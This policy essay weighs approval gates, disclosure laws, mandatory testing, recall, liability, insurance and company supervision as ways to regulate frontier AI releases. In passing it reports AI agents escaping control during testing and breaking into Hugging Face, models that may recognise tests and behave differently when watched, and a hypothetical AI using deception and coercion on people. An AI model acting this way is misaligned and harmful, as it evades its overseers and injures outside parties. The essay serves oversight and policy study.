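One side thinks gates should wait until the tests have matured. If officials can't measure danger, they may base decisions on political pressure or how well an application is written, and an approval may give customers false confidence. Very weak tests can also turn a gate into a ban, as in the worked example of the developer and the regulator. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that lighter rules, such as registration and incident reporting, could help officials learn which harms occur and how to measure them. *Certified Safe* favors gates but treats better evaluation as urgent preparation for them.

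Supporters of approval gates reply that drug regulators didn't wait for good tests to exist. Congress began requiring safety review before a drug could be sold in 1938, and didn't require proof of effectiveness until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell write that the FDA's standards developed "hand-in-hand" with pharmacology and experimental methods. A gate might improve AI testing in the same way, because a developer that couldn't sell its model without convincing evidence would have a strong reason to pay for better tests.

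The history of drug regulation only partly supports the idea that a gate improves testing. Scientists outside the FDA did much of the work of developing drug trials, and cancer researchers, especially at the National Cancer Institute, were critical to the agency's view of trials in phases. AI testing has also improved without a gate, through the work of AISI and METR, which have no power to stop a release. And a gate would encourage developers to look for tests their models can pass, which may not be the most informative ones. For a gate to improve testing, the regulator would have to keep control over which tests are used.

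The first approval gate for drugs also had tests that suited its most urgent problem. Simple animal tests could have caught the poison in 1937, even though nobody could yet run a modern clinical trial. Today's AI tests may be good enough for some equally blatant cases. A result like Mythos 5's 60% would justify delaying a release for open-ended security work, whatever the probability of a catastrophe. This supports starting with a gate that stops models with clearly bad results, while admitting that a pass doesn't prove much.

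Most results will be less clear, so the law has to assign the burden of proof. Suppose a regulator had to decide whether to approve Mythos 5.1 from AISI's scenarios alone. The model attacked in only 0.3% of runs, but it may have recognized the test. It would go on sale if officials had to prove it was dangerous, but would be delayed if the developer had to prove it was safe.

There are good reasons to put the burden on the developer, which knows the model best, can run more tests and will earn the profits. An official can reverse a delay by approving the model later, but some disasters are permanent. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that this is a problem for learning gradually from experience, and say the most catastrophic risks may call for stricter rules from the start.

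However, a model's benefits are uncertain too. No developer can prove the absence of dangers that nobody has imagined, so a workable burden of proof has to be one that a careful developer can meet. Carpenter and Ezell warn against adopting the most restrictive policy just because someone can imagine a horrific outcome, and say that officials should consider how people would respond to a danger as it developed.

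Developers might be able to meet a comparative standard, which would require them to show that a new model adds no significant danger beyond that of models already approved. Officials could give the same tests to the new and approved models, which would cancel out some of the tests' faults, but not differences in the models' awareness of being tested. A series of small increases in danger could also add up to a large one. The law could prevent this by requiring officials to compare every new model with a fixed baseline until they deliberately chose a new one.

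### Approval for a limited use or time

Officials could allow a staged release, in which a developer begins with a few customers, as an option between full approval and refusal. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) describes an informal version from June 2026, when the company limited its new models to a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request.

Real use provides evidence that a simulation can't, and it gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. It also produces much larger samples. If a serious failure happened once in 100,000 tasks, the developer would need about 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance that it occurred at least once. An early group of companies could provide that many, but someone would still have to notice the failure. In Anthropic's review, an automated scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then examined. The review found the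 four known incidents and no others as severe. Such a search is feasible, though officials would want to check how often the reviewing model misses an incident.

A staged release to trusted customers provides little evidence about misuse, however, because they are unlikely to use the model as criminals would. The limited stage also needs to last long enough for someone to study the results. OpenAI planned only days between releasing GPT-6 Astra to its first customers and releasing it to all paying ChatGPT users. An open-weight model has no limited stage once its weights are public.

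Drug regulators can also decide before they have all the evidence by accepting a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the result patients care about. For example, they might approve a cancer drug because it shrinks tumors, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Carpenter and Ezell note that most or all new drugs in some fields are now approved this way, although experts still argue about whether it is wise.

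Many AI tests are already surrogates. Medical researchers can later compare tumor size with survival, but there is no set of AI catastrophes to compare with test scores. Developers could still check surrogates against smaller failures. The report on GPT-6 Astra lists an attempt to forecast misbehavior by simulating its developer's own programming work. If forecasts like that matched the rate of incidents after release, officials would have reason to rely on them for similar incidents, but not for catastrophes.

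Conditional approval would combine these methods. Officials might approve Juniper for six months, for business customers on closed networks, while the developer compared the model's test scores with what happened in use. Drug companies have a poor record of finishing the research they promise to do after approval, which suggests that the approval should expire by law unless the results arrive. With an automatic expiry, unlike the open-ended certificate in *Certified Safe*, the developer would lose sales if it delayed the research, and officials could take the model off the market without proving that it was dangerous.

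## Would disclosure or mandatory testing without a veto be enough?

A government that doubts its tests could still require them, publish the results and let developers decide whether to release their models. A misleading test then couldn't keep a good model off the market. California, New York and the European Union already regulate frontier models without an approval gate, and OpenAI has proposed a federal system with mandatory government testing.

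### What the laws require before release

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill more than 50 people or do $1 billion in damage. By the time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

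Under SB 53, the developer chooses the standards in its own framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained in its analysis of the bill that developers only have to say whether and how they deal with catastrophic risk. But a developer must keep the commitments it publishes, and it may not make materially false statements about the risks. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but no official has the power under SB 53 to stop a release.

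New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers must register with a new state office by then, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). An earlier version of the bill would have prohibited the release of any model posing an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", the Future of Privacy Forum noted in 2025. Amendments dropped that ban and brought the law close to California's. They also cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The new office can write further rules. Governor Kathy Hochul said in September that the state could also require a "kill switch", according to Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026).

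The EU's AI Act goes further. Its strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross that threshold. It must test the model, including with adversarial attacks, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Developers have had these duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

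In the EU, developers don't need approval before releasing a model. But the Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model, and call on the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $65 billion, 3% is nearly $2 billion, whereas California's $1 million fine is about eight minutes of revenue.

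### How California's law is working

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, treats the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Governments may entrench bad policies if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by letting developers design their own safeguards while requiring them to disclose the evidence, which officials gain some ability to check. The phrase "trust but verify" comes from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group wrote after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047.

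So far, California has made more progress on trust than on verification. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step, but say the state still needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and will depend on whistleblowers, journalists and the attorney general's suspicions.

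The law may have changed little about what the largest developers publish. Most already issued a technical report, or system card, with each new model, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that a card with the required information satisfies the duty to disclose. The law still matters if a developer wants to stop publishing, because it can no longer do so without being noticed.

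Incident reporting is new and hard to judge from outside. The Office of Emergency Services will publish its first anonymized summaries in 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 came from company announcements and outside evaluators.

The definition of an incident may also be too narrow. New York's law covers, among other incidents, a model subverting its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it. California's wording is similar. A developer could plausibly decide that an agent's intrusion into a stranger's website didn't qualify. Even when a developer reports an incident, the state laws don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep, as LaRoche (2026) points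 out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*.

Newsom once said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". In November 2026 his administration recommended that the state set minimum standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment, according to *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under the recommendations, the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

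On December 7, legislators introduced a bill, AB 1, to put some of this into law. Mowshowitz (2026), who supports the bill, writes in *RTFB* that it would place evaluators inside frontier companies, lower the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations and allow emergency shutdowns. California is therefore moving from disclosure toward compulsory testing and something like recall. As announced, the administration's recommendations would not make every developer wait for an official's approval.

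### What OpenAI proposes

OpenAI's blueprint of June 2, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, is the most detailed proposal for testing without a veto. Congress would first make CAISI permanent, fund it, let it hire quickly at competitive pay, and give it access to classified computers. The most capable models would have to undergo CAISI's evaluation before public release only once it had enough expertise and capacity.

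CAISI would test what the model can do, how well its safeguards work and how risky the finished system is. It would recommend mitigations, such as stronger safeguards, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would decide whether to deploy, then publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded to them. The law would also say how much a model could change before it needed another evaluation.

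CAISI would have a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline for any reason, including a shortage of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI gives several reasons for this design. It values iterative deployment, in which a company releases models in small steps and learns from their use, and a slow review would discourage that. It also thinks a healthy system needs several sources of expertise instead of a single gatekeeper, and it wants developers to remain responsible for their decisions. The last reason has some merit, because a company could use an official approval to deflect blame. But OpenAI also writes that democratic governments, and not companies acting alone, must determine the safeguards. That is hard to reconcile with letting a company make the final decision on whether a safeguard is good enough.

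The policy analyst Dean Ball, who now works at OpenAI, called the plan reasonable. He argued that a civilian agency working mostly in the open would keep testing from turning into a licensing system. He thought the classified process in Trump's June executive order was more likely to lead to one.

The blueprint does attach some consequences to testing. Federal agencies could not use a frontier system that had not undergone a recognized safety evaluation. A developer that released a model after CAISI missed its deadline might therefore be free to sell it to the public but not to the government. Outside assessors would also periodically examine powerful models that developers use internally, which an evaluation before public release would miss.

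### What happens when the testers run late?

In its commentary on the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology argues that an evaluator isn't really a gate if it can't withhold permission. It compares the arrangement to "a well-funded government red team" (a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses) combined with a duty to disclose. The deadline makes this worse because the requirement binds only as far as CAISI's capacity allows, so it is weakest when the agency is busiest.

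Suppose CAISI has 60 days to evaluate each model, and three teams that each need 40 days per evaluation. If six developers submit models in the same week, the first three evaluations finish on day 40 and the other three on day 80. Under OpenAI's rule, developers could legally start selling the last three models on day 60, before CAISI had any findings on them to publish. The public would know less about those models than about the first three.

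The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. An extra 30 days would be enough to finish all six evaluations. But if each developer submitted another version every seven weeks, CAISI would receive six models in the time it took to evaluate fewer than four. The queue would keep growing until the extension was too short, and Congress would have to pay for more teams or require evaluations of fewer updates.

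The law also has to say when the clock starts. If it starts when the developer files a form, the developer could gain by taking three weeks to give CAISI proper access. It would be better to start the clock once the testers have everything they need, and to stop it whenever the developer changes the model.

The FDA worked under a similar deadline after 1938. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed thalidomide, repeatedly told the company that its application was incomplete, and each new submission restarted the clock. The deadline did not force thalidomide onto the market, because Kelsey could refuse the application. Under OpenAI's rule, a CAISI reviewer with the same doubts could only publish a warning.

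OpenAI's proposal would make the evaluation compulsory only after CAISI was ready, which should mean fewer missed deadlines. But it would also have Congress override state laws on the same risks. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that Congress could override those laws quickly, while agreed tests and qualified assessors might take years. In the meantime, developers could face neither state rules nor a working federal system.

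### One disagreement under seven sets of rules

To see what a veto adds, suppose Juniper's developer plans to release it on Monday. Testers have found that Juniper's safeguards often fail when a user with little training asks for help with a dangerous virus. The developer says this isn't serious because most of the information is in textbooks and its monitoring will catch anyone who keeps asking.

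| Rules | Who acts next | Power to stop Juniper | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The developer publishes its risk assessment and releases Juniper | None. The attorney general can seek a fine if the developer misled the public or broke its own framework | No stop |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The developer does the same | None, though the state can seek fines and write further rules | No stop |
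| EU AI Act | The developer decides, and the Commission can then investigate | The Commission can call for restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by large fines | Probably weeks or months |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer publishes CAISI's findings with its reply, and can release Juniper | None | No stop |
| Recall power alone | Officials gather evidence after release and issue an order | They can take Juniper off the market | Hours after the order if the developer hosts Juniper, but the order may take months |
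| Gate with a deadline | Officials must object before time runs out | They can refuse | Juniper never goes on sale if they object in time |
| Gate without a deadline | The developer must persuade officials or change Juniper | Officials can refuse, or simply not approve | Juniper waits from the start |

Under SB 53, the RAISE Act or OpenAI's blueprint, Juniper goes on sale on Monday and the argument continues afterward. CAISI's published warning might put off some customers and would be useful evidence if someone later sued. With a veto, Juniper stays off the market during the argument, so the developer has a reason to settle it quickly, perhaps by running a study with real biology students or fixing the safeguard. Without a veto, the fix is optional, and new evidence can only hurt the developer because Juniper is already on sale.

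Officials can also be wrong, and a veto then keeps useful models from people. Suppose that releasing a safe model brings society a benefit of 20, while releasing a dangerous one causes a net loss of 180. If a mistaken refusal lasts three months, society might lose a quarter of the benefit, or 5. The veto then does more good than harm if officials are right in more than 1 in 37 disagreements. That threshold would rise to 1 in 10 if they never corrected their mistakes. If a dangerous model would cause a net loss of only 10, the threshold would be 1 in 3, even with mistakes corrected after three months.

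The numbers in this example are invented, but it illustrates why a veto suits catastrophic risks better than ordinary ones, and why a fast appeal is valuable. Officials with weak tests could still do some good by imposing short delays, as long as they changed their minds when the developer brought better evidence.

A formal veto might matter less if the government would stop an alarming release anyway. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, expects that if an evaluation came back "flashing red" and the warning was loud enough, the executive branch and the major developers would act, with or without specific authority. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says that the Trump administration already regularly prevents releases using criteria it hasn't specified.

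Informal pressure is a poor replacement for a legal power. It works best on companies that want the government's goodwill, and an official can apply it to one company while ignoring another with a similar model. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that frontier safety rules will fail unless they are predictable and treat developers equally. Congress may therefore be choosing between a formal veto, with written reasons and a right of appeal, and an informal one that officials exercise by pressuring companies.

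### Is a recall power a veto in disguise?

*Certified Safe* argues that recall power amounts to approval power, based on how developers would respond to the threat of a recall. A developer that expects a recall has no reason to release the model, so it will ask the regulator first. If officials say they would recall the model, the developer will fix it or give it up, just as it would if they had refused approval.

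The threat of a recall works when the recall is certain and quick. Suppose Juniper costs $150 million to launch and then earns $100 million a month. A developer that expected a recall after one week would earn about $23 million, for a net loss of about $127 million, so it would ask first. If it expected the recall to take six months, it would earn $600 million, for a net gain of $450 million. With these figures, the threat works like a veto only if officials can act within about six weeks.

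Delay also makes a recall harder to order. After six months, hospitals and software companies may have built Juniper into their work, and they would join the developer in objecting. Officials who would have refused Juniper before release might hesitate to take it away from millions of people.

Car regulation is a useful test of the argument because American carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if a defect appears, but carmakers don't need its approval to sell a new model. The threat of a recall influences how companies design cars, but it hasn't made the agency an approval regulator like the FAA. The European Commission's recall power over AI hasn't made it one either.

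Recall is easier for an AI model that its developer hosts than for drugs or cars. The developer can switch the model off everywhere at once, whereas the FDA had to track down bottles of the sulfanilamide elixir across the country. An emergency shutdown power is therefore worth having even alongside a gate, to deal with dangers that appear only in use. But a shutdown can't undo what the model has already done, and a user who got help with a weapon would still have the instructions.

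Recall fails almost completely for an open-weight model, because people can keep using the copies they have. Honest businesses would probably obey an order to stop, but officials are most worried about other users. Incident reporting is also weak here because, as the Institute for Security and Technology notes, a developer can't observe incidents once the weights are out.

Lawmakers could treat the two kinds of release differently. A developer could sell access to a hosted model after compulsory testing, with officials ready to shut it down, but would need approval before publishing the weights. This would burden open-weight developers more than others, though it would require approval where a mistake is hardest to correct.

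### Lighter rules as a first step

Lighter rules are easier to pass. SB 1047 would have banned releases that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. New York dropped a similar ban. CSIS finds that the most demanding proposals have generally failed, while modest ones that follow existing industry practice have become law. Illinois now has a disclosure law too, and a federal bill from July 2026 would require transparency reports nationally. That bill allows fines of up to $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026), so a long violation could be a large expense for a developer. A disclosure law in 2026 may therefore protect people better than an approval law that Congress might not pass until 2030, if at all.

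Disclosure rules also adapt more easily. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. A developer can revise its framework when a new danger appears, while a regulator might need a year to change a required test. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says that annual updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports give officials a continuous flow of information, unlike a single decision before release.

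The information could also help regulators design a later gate, if the law requires the right information. General descriptions of a company's safety process won't be much use. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that SB 53 provides disclosure of intent, but that dealing with catastrophic risk requires verified compliance. A future approval regulator would learn more from the results of the same tests run on every model, developers' forecasts of those results, and a confidential record of what went wrong after release.

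Compulsory testing without a veto would produce another valuable record. Each time CAISI recommended a safeguard or a delay and the developer refused, officials could write down both sides' predictions and later compare them with what happened. If developers almost always followed CAISI's advice, a veto would seldom change the outcome. If they often ignored it and serious incidents followed, Congress would have direct evidence for a veto. But with only a few disagreements a year, collecting enough evidence could take a long time, and several years without a catastrophe wouldn't show that the ignored warnings were wrong.

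Developers might also be more open with testers who can't block a sale. An engineer who tells an adviser about a worrying result risks embarrassing the company in a public report, while telling a regulator with a veto could cost it months of revenue. A gate therefore gives developers more reason to hide evidence, even as it gives officials more power to demand it. Voluntary testing has produced some very unflattering findings about frontier models, which suggests that cooperation can work, at least with willing developers.

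Starting with a modest law can also keep stronger ones from following. Mowshowitz worries that politicians will pass a modest federal law, override the states and conclude that they have dealt with frontier risk. A draft of the Great American AI Act would override state laws on AI model development for three years, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). California was able to propose stronger rules within a year of SB 53 taking effect because no federal law prevented it.

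Congress could instead begin with testing and write the next step into the same law. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* calls for a fair and clearly defined procedure to prohibit, restrict or pause deployment in the most serious cases. At first, CAISI could order a 60-day pause after a serious finding but would need a court's agreement to extend it. Most models would go on sale without waiting for formal approval, but Juniper's developer would have to answer the testers before going ahead with Monday's release. The law could then make CAISI's objections binding after three years unless Congress voted otherwise, so the stronger system would take effect without further action by Congress.

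## Would liability, insurance or supervision of the whole company work better?

Under an approval gate, a testing requirement or a disclosure law, a developer must meet its duties before it releases a model. A government could instead make the developer pay for harm after it happens, or supervise the company as a whole and let its managers decide on each release. Either way, officials would no longer have to judge each model.

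Tort law, the law on accidental harm, already applies to AI developers. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, explain that everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. A developer that breaks this duty is negligent and owes compensation for any harm that results. Under strict liability, it would owe compensation even if it had been careful. American courts apply strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas, and are reluctant to add more.

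### Shavell's four tests

The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that the choice between liability and safety regulation depends on four things: whether companies or officials know more about the risk, whether a company could pay for all the harm it caused, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run.

Liability has the advantage of using what developers know. A developer knows more than any agency about its model and about what a precaution would cost. If it must pay for harm, it has a reason to take precautions that no official would have thought of. But developers can miss things too. KQED reported that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the platform stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own testing. Van der Merwe and colleagues also compare the problem to the winner's curse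 at an auction, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize. If every developer relies on its own estimate of the danger, the boldest releases will tend to come from the company that has underestimated it most.

Liability does worse when the harm is very large. A company can't lose more than it has, so once the damage is enough to bankrupt it, further damage costs it nothing. The biggest developers could probably pay for $1 billion in damage, but no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

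A developer may also escape a lawsuit because victims have to show what caused their losses. If a criminal uses AI to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that this can reward developers for publishing a model's weights, which is the riskier kind of release, because they then lack the logs that a developer hosting its own model can keep and that would help prove its part in an attack.

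Liability is cheaper to run than regulation, as Shavell (2012) argued in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*. Officials have to check whether companies obey a regulation even if nothing goes wrong, but a court examines how careful a company was only after someone is hurt. In the earlier worked example, 6 dangerous models out of every 100 passed the safety test. A regulator would have to review all 100, while the courts would hear six cases. This saves money when the accidents are ordinary, but six catastrophes would cost far more than the reviews.

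Liability therefore suits harms that victims can trace to a developer and that the developer can afford to compensate. The worst harms that frontier AI could cause would often be too hard to trace or too large to compensate, and sometimes both.

### How much must the developer be able to pay?

In the worked example, a developer that could pay only 10 for harm of 200 released its model untested. Suppose the courts could instead make it pay L. The model still has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and releasing it earns the developer 10 and brings society 20 in all. A test costs 1. Of all models, 69% pass, including the 6% that are dangerous but pass by mistake.

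The developer has three choices, with these expected payoffs:

- Release the model untested: 10 − 0.3L
- Test it and release it only after a pass: 6.9 − 0.06L − 1 = 5.9 − 0.06L
- Abandon it: 0

Testing is better for the developer than releasing the model untested if 5.9 − 0.06L > 10 − 0.3L, so L must be more than about 17. Testing is better than giving up if 0.06L is less than 5.9, so L must be less than about 98. Between 17 and 98, the developer tests the model voluntarily, and society's expected payoff is 0.8, the same as with a gate. Liability can therefore match a gate when the developer can pay enough.

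If L is above 98, the developer abandons a model that would have done slightly more good than harm. If it had to pay the full 200, its expected payoff from testing would be 5.9 − 12 = −6.1, because it would bear all of the harm but receive only half of the benefit. If it received the full benefit of 20, it would go ahead for any L up to about 213.

Liability can even do better than a gate if the developer knows of a second test that is as good as the first and whose errors are unrelated. Running both tests gives the developer an expected payoff of 4.1 − 0.012L, which beats running one test when L is above 37.5 and is still positive when L is 200. The second test raises society's payoff from 0.8 to 7.5, but the regulator in the example would have accepted just one test.

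These figures are for a developer that always pays when its model does harm. If a developer has 60 to lose but expects victims to win only one case in four, its expected payment is 15. That is below 17, so it releases the model untested.

### Weil's case for liability at the center

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that liability should be the main way to govern AI. He thinks the main problem with frontier AI is that developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, and that the direct remedy is to make them pay. He prefers strict liability, partly because a court wouldn't have to decide what counts as reasonable care in such a technical field. Developers would also have a reason to keep looking for new safety methods after adopting the standard ones. If strict liability discouraged useful models, Weil would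 have the government subsidize their benefits instead of excusing their harms. In the worked example, a subsidy of 10 for each released model would be enough.

Some disasters would be too large for anyone to pay for, so Weil would have courts award punitive damages for near misses. He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial and uses deception and coercion to recruit 100 people. The drug does each of them $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. A jury finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected loss of $2 billion. Weil would therefore add $2 billion in punitive damages, or $20 million for each victim.

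Weil admits that this would be hard under current law. Courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they are wary of awards many times larger than the compensation. Here the award would be 200 times larger. The jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that didn't happen. Weil fairly replies that approval doesn't avoid this problem, because any regulator has to make a similar estimate, and has to make it before the system has failed and revealed something about its dangers.

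The bigger difficulty is that near misses may be rare. If only one deployment like this in ten led to such a lawsuit, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for imposing a $2 billion risk. The court could award $20 billion to make up for the deployments that never lead to a lawsuit, but few developers could pay it. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil also accepted that companies might work hard to eliminate small accidents without doing much about catastrophic ones. A model that behaved well until it had a chance to do enormous harm would produce no near misses for the courts to punish.

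Weil was responding to van der Merwe and colleagues, who think tort law is a useful supplement to regulation but can't replace it. They note that a case can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and that most claims settle before a court makes new law. Weil agrees that judges may be too slow, and wants legislatures to write the liability rules in advance.

### Can liability make developers less careful?

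Ramakrishnan's 2026 article adds the more serious objection that liability can discourage developers from looking for danger. An alarming test result may become the best evidence against the company in court, and a company that knew about a danger may owe punitive damages as well as compensation. Strict liability doesn't solve this. A developer facing a ruinous claim might also rush out riskier models in the hope of earning enough to survive.

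Bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to take expensive precautions. Ramakrishnan describes a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three sets of safety measures. The table shows the total cost of each under strict liability.

| Safety measures | Price | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
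|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The developer would choose the basic measures, although the comprehensive ones are much better for society. Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because a careful developer might then owe nothing. This would help if courts excused any developer that took the advanced measures, because those would become its cheapest choice, at $50 million. But if courts insisted on the comprehensive measures, the developer would still save $140 million by taking the basic ones and risking bankruptcy. A regulator could require the comprehensive measures before release.

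In a 2024 newspaper article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", Ramakrishnan argued that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous abilities hadn't yet emerged. He now thinks they are emerging, and that officials or independent experts need legal power to make sure developers investigate and reduce risks before anyone is harmed. That could mean an approval gate, though he doesn't specifically ask for one.

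### Insurers as gatekeepers

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance, and more of it for models with more dangerous abilities. A developer that couldn't find an affordable policy, or raise enough money to cover the risk itself, couldn't deploy its model. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" between liability and regulation, and it is in effect an approval gate where an insurance company makes the decision.

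In the worked example, an insurer that covered the full harm of 200 would have to charge at least 60 for an untested model, about 17 after one passed test and about 4 after two. The developer earns 10 from a release, so it could afford the policy only after two passed tests. The insurer would therefore be stricter than the regulator. It would also have the money to compensate victims, even if the developer were a small startup.

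But the insurer needs to know how likely a catastrophe is, and it would have no more past catastrophes to learn from than a regulator. If experts put the chance of a $1 billion accident anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, a fair premium could be between $10,000 and $10 million. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that insurers usually cap what they will pay, and may be unable to insure these risks. They add that some researchers think people exaggerate how well insurers monitor their customers. In 2024 it wasn't clear from public information whether frontier developers had this kind of insurance.

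The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power. Operators had to buy insurance, but the act limited their liability, so the public effectively bore the risk of larger losses. Weil rejects this model for AI because developers would have less reason to prevent the worst accidents. Without a limit, though, there may be no insurer willing to sell the policy, in which case compulsory insurance would become a ban on deployment.

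### California's suit against OpenAI

The legal response to the Hugging Face break-in gives some idea of how quickly liability works. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, 2026. Alabama had opened an investigation by late August, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). California announced its own in September and served a subpoena on September 30. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued on November 16, almost four months after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

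Bonta argues that OpenAI's practices endanger the public so much that they are a public nuisance under state law. He wants a judge to order the company to change them and to give up any profits they produced (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The state is also seeking $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of its law on unfair business practices (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

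Those penalties could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. The complaint says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing. The two entities would owe $400,000 between them if the court counted 80 violations, and $5 billion if it counted one for each of a million misled users.

The investigation has already produced information. According to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents. The prospect of legal trouble may also have affected the company before anyone sued. In August, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. But it was also preparing to go public and had just suffered a very embarrassing failure, so it is hard to know how much the law contributed.

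Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Even if that is no defense, it points to a weakness of regulating through lawsuits, because an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, who may be running similar tests. The judge would also have to decide, without a regulator's technical staff, how a company should isolate its agents and whether OpenAI had complied.

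Four months is fast for a case this complicated, and a final judgment could take much longer. That delay is tolerable here because the damage was limited. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets and affected nothing else that its customers use. A court order issued months after an attack on a hospital network or a power grid would be much less useful.

### Supervising the company

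In 2025, Dean Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating frontier developers as companies instead of regulating each model. They say the main task for now is to reduce uncertainty about the risks. The rules could range from disclosure to government involvement as intensive as that for nuclear plants.

A supervisor might examine how a developer protects its weights, monitors its agents, investigates accidents and decides whether a model is ready. It could do this at any time, even when no release is planned. The Hugging Face attack came from poorly isolated tests, and a supervisor could have found that weakness without reviewing any particular model.

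Ball expands on the reasons in *What Should Be Done* (2026), an essay he wrote shortly before joining OpenAI. Supervision covers internal deployment and the company's own decisions, and nobody has to define when a changed model becomes a new product. Ball also thinks developers may eventually update a model's weights every day, or keep different weights for every user. An approval gate designed for occasional releases would be useless for such a model, but examiners could still check how the company controlled the updates.

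Supervision doesn't remove the need for good tests. A well-run company with excellent records can still produce a dangerous model if nobody knows how to measure the danger. The law would still need a threshold to decide which companies to cover.

Examiners may also notice a problem and fail to get it fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. Supervisors of AI companies could have the power to stop a release, but they would then have to decide when a particular model was too dangerous, which is the hardest part of model approval. They would, however, already know the company well.

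### Licensed private regulators

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a market in regulation. The government would set required outcomes, such as a maximum accident rate, and license private regulators to work out how to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators, and the regulators would compete for their business. If a regulator's clients had too many accidents, the government could take away its license.

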